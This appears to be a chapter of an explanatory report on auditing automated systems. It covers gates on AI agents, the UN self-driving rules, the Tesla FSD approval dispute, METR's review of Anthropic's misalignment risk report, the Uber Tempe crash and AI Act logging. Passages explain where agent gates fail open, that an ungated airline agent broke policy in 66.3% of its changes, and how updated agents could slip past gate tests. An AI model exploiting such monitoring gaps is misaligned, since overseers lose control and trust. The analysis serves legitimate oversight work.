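Here too, two sets of rules could agree and still share a mistake. The hand-written reference rules matched all 228 refusals that the compiled airline rules made on recorded runs, but both sets wrongly treated a cabin upgrade on a basic-economy ticket as a forbidden flight change. Yu and colleagues found four such false refusals only when they compared a sample with the policy itself.

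For an auditor, a useful record of a monitor or gate would include:

- its version, its rules or threshold, and the runs that set them
- counts of detected failures, missed failures and false alarms, with the counting method
- the time from the start of a hazard to the end of the response
- the actions that skip the check
- what happens if the monitor itself crashes.

The last two items determine which calls a guarantee covers. If one of Reddy and colleagues' gates crashes, their software lets the call through. Anthropic's gate does not check edits to files inside the user's project, because users can review and undo them. In both cases, a guarantee that the agent cannot do something holds only for calls that a working gate checks.

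A guarantee for a gated system also doesn't apply to the same agent without its gate. With the same model, Yu and colleagues' airline agent broke the policy in 2.6% of its changes with the gate and 66.3% without it. If someone connects the agent to a new tool that the gate doesn't cover, the 66.3% figure is the better guide to what may happen.

The developer should therefore keep testing the ungated agent as well, in a simulator where its mistakes do no harm. Suppose the agent proposes a forbidden action in 1% of runs and the gate misses 2% of those proposals, so that the action takes place in 0.02% of runs. If an update makes the agent propose it in 10% of runs, the rate rises to 0.2%, even if the gate still misses only 2%. The rate could rise further if the updated agent phrases its calls in ways that the gate's tests did not cover.

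## How regulators and investigators use the records

Developers normally decide which records to keep and who can see them, but laws limit this freedom. A regulator can require certain records before a product goes on sale and while people use it, and an investigator can demand them after an accident.

### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, WP.29, the UN's forum of vehicle regulators, adopted the first global rules for self-driving cars. There are two versions because the countries belong to two treaties (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*). UN Regulation 185 is for places such as the EU and Japan, where an authority must approve each vehicle type before sale. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for countries such as Canada, China and the US, which decide how much of it to put into national law.

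Regulation 185 is not yet in force. Countries have six months from the formal notice of 30 July to object (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gives a much shorter wait of "roughly one month".

Both versions require much the same evidence from the manufacturer:

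| Requirement | What the manufacturer has to provide |
|---|---|
| Safety management system | Audited procedures for managing risk throughout the system's life |
| Safety case | Claims, arguments and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk |
| Tests | Results from simulation, closed tracks and real roads, with evidence that the test environments are credible |
| In-service monitoring | Prompt reports of critical events, follow-up reports within 30 days where required, and yearly safety data |
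| Data storage | A system in each vehicle that records safety-relevant data |

Reportable events include collisions, emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the operational design domain. The rules are also based on the assumption that the software does not learn while the car is in use. Its parameters therefore change only when the manufacturer updates them, so an auditor can match each record to a software version.

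The safety management system mainly provides evidence of the developer's care, while tests and monitoring provide evidence of the car's behaviour. The rules set few pass/fail criteria for that behaviour. According to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative told WP.29 that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria.

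An older UN regulation on automated lane keeping, No. 157, shows what a pass mark looks like. If a slower vehicle cuts in, and has been visibly moving sideways for long enough, the car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is more than

$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2\times 6}+0.35\ \text{seconds}$$

Here $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the difference in speed in metres per second. The first term is the time needed if the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and the second allows for delay. For a difference of 10 metres per second, the limit is about 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres, which anyone with a test track can check.

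Under the new rules, the car must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, told the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, that this comparison is insufficient without objective criteria. Proposed guidance, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, would let manufacturers choose how to make the comparison, as long as they explain their choice. One manufacturer could compare its car with crash statistics, and another with a model of a driver's reaction time. Both comparisons can be reasonable, but an auditor could not tell from the two safety cases which car is safer.

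### What the authority checks itself

According to Consumer Reports, the draft rules have the authority review the management system's documents, evaluate the safety case and, if it chooses, run confirmatory tests. UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) also includes confirmatory testing in the compliance assessment. Most of the test evidence therefore comes from the manufacturer, and the authority uses its own tests to check it.

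An authority that runs a few tests of its own can expose a badly misleading record but cannot measure a low failure rate. Suppose a manufacturer reports 200 passes in 200 stopping tests, and the authority runs 10 more. If the car actually fails 20% of the time, the authority has an 89% chance of seeing at least one failure. If it fails 5% of the time, the chance is only 40%.

The authority can learn more from its tests by choosing cases that the manufacturer left out. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal from April, would let the assessor identify missing scenarios and ask for more evidence. The assessor could also vary the starting conditions, including to ones at the edge of the operational design domain or outside it. This is a sensible response to the finding that learned driving systems sometimes pass a hard case and fail an easier one. But the extra tests would follow agreed protocols, so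 the manufacturer might be able to prepare for them.

Countries that accept another country's approval depend on how well the authority that granted it did its work. UNECE's *ADS* (2026) records that Switzerland asked whether the rules on authorities' competence also cover the country that receives an approval, and the UK's representative replied that they cover only the authority that grants it. In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and Consumer Reports warns that without independent evaluation, a safety case could become a "documentation exercise".

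### Approval first, monitoring afterwards

The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. Under Regulation 2022/1426, the manufacturer's documentation has to supplement the tests because these systems are so complex. The approval authority also conducts tests, and JRC (2025), a report from the European Commission's research centre, offers guidance on them.

In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) argues that these rules never resolve the uncertainty about a car's behaviour before approval. Jenna Burrell had earlier given three reasons why outsiders cannot understand an algorithm: companies keep it secret, most people lack the technical skill, and machine learning works in ways that are hard for anyone to follow. Eriksson adds a fourth, which is that some behaviour emerges only from interactions in open surroundings. Even an authority with the complete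 software and enough experts could not work out from the software how a car and a hesitant cyclist will respond to each other.

On this analysis, the EU responds to the problem by limiting where the car may drive, testing the behaviour of the whole system in scenarios rather than inspecting its components, and relying more on road tests and surveillance after sale. As a result, testing and deployment are no longer separate stages, and the public become experimental subjects.

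The main argument for approving first and monitoring afterwards is that no practical amount of testing can show beforehand whether a self-driving fleet is safe. A fleet has to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers, and Waymo covered that distance only by carrying passengers. People also share the road with new drivers who have passed one short test. That comparison is imperfect because a software fault, unlike one new driver's bad habit, is present in every car that runs the same version.

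The same arithmetic applies to monitoring after approval. Suppose an authority approves 1,000 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year. If the cars match the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the fleet has a 42% chance of at least one death in the first year. A fleet twice as dangerous as human drivers still has a 34% chance of none. The authority therefore learns little from a year's deaths and needs measures that give an earlier signal.

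The European Commission has looked for measures that warn of a crash, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). In a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, and the time to collision did so with an AUROC of 0.832. The data came from human drivers, so a learned system might crash without the same warning signs. Consumer Reports wants manufacturers to report the miles driven with the system on, because safety is hard to judge from a crash count without the distance driven.

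Eriksson's description seems right, and the UN rules follow the same approach. How acceptable the experiment is depends on its size and on whether someone can end it quickly. The UN rules require that the driving system can be switched off remotely and kept off until its authorisation is restored. The authority still has to decide when to act. California, for example, barred Waymo from freeways only after repeated incidents in construction zones.

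### The dispute over Tesla's approval

In April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving and has since argued for approval across the EU. Despite its name, the system only assists the driver, who must pay attention at all times, so the new rules on automated driving don't cover it. The dispute over its approval is still a good test of how much outsiders can learn from a regulator's review.

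According to *Tesla submitted self-produced FSD safety figures* (Jha, 2026), Tesla gave regulators in Sweden and the Netherlands safety figures it had produced itself. Reuters reported that the figures were inflated. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, replied that it had not relied on them and had done its own "extensive testing" on closed tracks and public roads (Kirkham and Mannes, 2026, *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret*). RDW did not explain how it had measured performance or safety.

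A company can produce misleading figures without falsifying any data. Suppose that people crash once per million miles on motorways and four times per million miles on city streets, and that they drive equally far on both. Their average is 2.5 crashes per million miles. A system that crashes as often as people on each type of road, but does 90% of its driving on motorways, averages 1.3. The company could truthfully advertise 48% fewer crashes than human drivers, although its system is no safer on either type of road. An outsider can detect this error only with separate figures for each type of road.

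RDW says that publishing its review would reveal Tesla's commercial secrets. Emails that Reuters obtained through a public-records request show that Tesla had pressed RDW for confidentiality since late 2024. European experts in vehicle-safety law told Kirkham and Mannes that RDW was withholding far too much.

If RDW's tests were good, they provide evidence that is independent of Tesla, but outsiders don't have the access they need to judge whether the tests were good. RDW could probably publish the number of runs, the road conditions, the pass criteria and the failures without revealing much about how Tesla's software works. Other countries could then repeat some of the tests.

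*Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla's self-driving software* (Vimal, 2026) reports that the Swedish transport authority urged the EU to reject the system unless Tesla removes its ability to exceed speed limits. This objection concerns what the system should be allowed to do, so more test data would not answer it. A car can pass every test in RDW's files and still behave in a way that another country considers unacceptable.

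### An outside reader of Anthropic's evidence

On 20 October 2026, METR published a review of a section of a risk report by Anthropic, which develops language models. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

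METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report could have agreed with its conclusion and still trusted the monitoring too much. That matters for the next model because arguments based on limited capabilities weaken as capabilities grow.

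The public still has to trust METR's account of what the withheld examples show. This is better than relying on Anthropic's account alone, since METR published criticism of the company as well as agreement. But an outside reviewer who depends on the developer for access usually cannot be sure of having seen everything relevant. *Governing AI safety through independent audits* (Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues, 2021) proposed making independent audits a regular part of oversight, based on risk assessments made in advance, audit trails recorded during operation and adherence to the law.

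### Reading the trail backwards in Tempe

An investigator starts from the harm and works back through the log to the tests and the requirements. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's log:

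| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other object in turn | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's path |
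| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors had detected her in time for the car to stop. With 2.6 seconds left, the car was about 50 metres away and travelling at about 20 metres per second. Hard braking at 7 metres per second squared would have stopped it in about 28 metres. With 1.2 seconds left, it was only about 22 metres away and needed nearly 27 to stop.

The software's design explains much of what the log recorded. Each time the software reclassified an object, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It therefore kept treating a woman who was steadily crossing the road as a new object with no history of movement. The designers had also made no provision for pedestrians who cross the road away from a crossing. When the software recognised the danger, it waited one second before responding, a delay Uber had introduced because false alarms could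 cause unnecessary hard braking. The car sounded an alert and began to slow down only 0.2 seconds before impact.

A traceability table would not necessarily have exposed these faults. The one-second delay worked as designed, so it would have passed a test. Nobody had written a requirement for people crossing elsewhere, so the table would have shown no missing link. In Grimm and colleagues' terms, this was a semantic failure as well as a testing failure.

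Uber relied on the operator to intervene, but a camera inside the car recorded her looking at her phone for much of the trip. Uber rarely reviewed such recordings of its operators, so it did not use the evidence it had that its main safeguard was unreliable. It had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's later simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

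The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. The same records thus supported findings about both the car's behaviour and the company's safety practices. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

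Uber later ran revised software on the recorded sensor data. The new version correctly classified Herzberg at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the impact. This is good evidence that the revision fixed the failure in this case, although Uber ran the check itself and one case cannot show how the new version handles other cases.

### What recorders can capture

The investigators could find these faults because Uber's software had separate stages that recorded their intermediate results. A single network that turns camera images into steering and braking has no step that must output "bicycle" or a predicted path. Japan raised this problem in an October 2026 paper for the UN group that maintains the driving rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, Japan cited limited visibility into decisions, poor reproducibility and difficulty in finding the cause of an accident, and proposed that the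 group consider special requirements for such systems.

The event data recorders in ordinary cars capture much less than Uber's log did, typically a few values such as speed and braking. In Tempe, such a recorder would have shown that the car barely slowed before the impact, but not that the software had detected anyone. It might not have saved a record at all, because US rules only require a recorder to trigger when the speed changes by at least 8 kilometres per hour within 0.15 seconds. A 2,000-kilogram car that hits a 70-kilogram person at 39 miles per hour loses only about 2 kilometres per hour. Some vehicles have recorders with other triggers, and a UN group formed in late 2026 is to consider more sensitive triggers and recorders that survive fires.

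The new UN rules include a data storage system designed for automated driving. Under the guidance proposals that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, authorised people could read its data through an interface that follows a public standard, and the car could show when someone turned automated driving on or off. This can settle whether a person or the software was driving, which is often the first point of dispute after a crash.

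Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed a more general recorder in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017). They argued that every robot and autonomous system should carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder to continuously store sensor data and relevant internal states, because investigators may otherwise be unable to find out what the robot did and why.

Such a recorder could narrow down a fault in the restaurant robot. If the robot hits a waiter who was one metre away and the record shows a distance of three metres, the sensor was wrong. If the record shows one metre and a command to continue at full speed, the fault lies in the policy or the software around it. For a hand-written controller, the investigator can then look up the rule that produced the command. For a network, the recorder can store the input, the output and every intermediate value, but none of these explains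 why the network produced the command. Recording the model's own explanation would not help much, because it can omit what influenced the output.

An investigator who has the exact input, the model version and any internal memory from before the event may be able to rerun the decision with one thing changed, such as a bicycle removed from the image. Storing the exact input takes far more space than storing a list of speeds. Eight high-definition cameras at 30 frames per second produce about 1.5 gigabytes a second before compression, or 30 gigabytes in 20 seconds. Compression reduces this greatly, but it also alters the pixels, so the network may respond differently to the stored image than to the original.

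Even a perfect replay explains only one event. To find out how often the network would fail to respond to a person with a bicycle on a dark road, the developer has to create new tests that vary the details of the event.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk, and must support monitoring by the provider, who supplies the system, and the deployer, who uses it. The Act does not list the fields that most systems must log, but systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features must log the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

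These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as assessing creditworthiness, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). Cars and aircraft are largely exempt because they have their own approval laws, but the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

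Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years. If a bank deletes its mortgage system's logs after the minimum period, a customer who suspects discrimination a year after a refusal may find that the record of the decision is gone, even though the test results in the technical documentation still exist.
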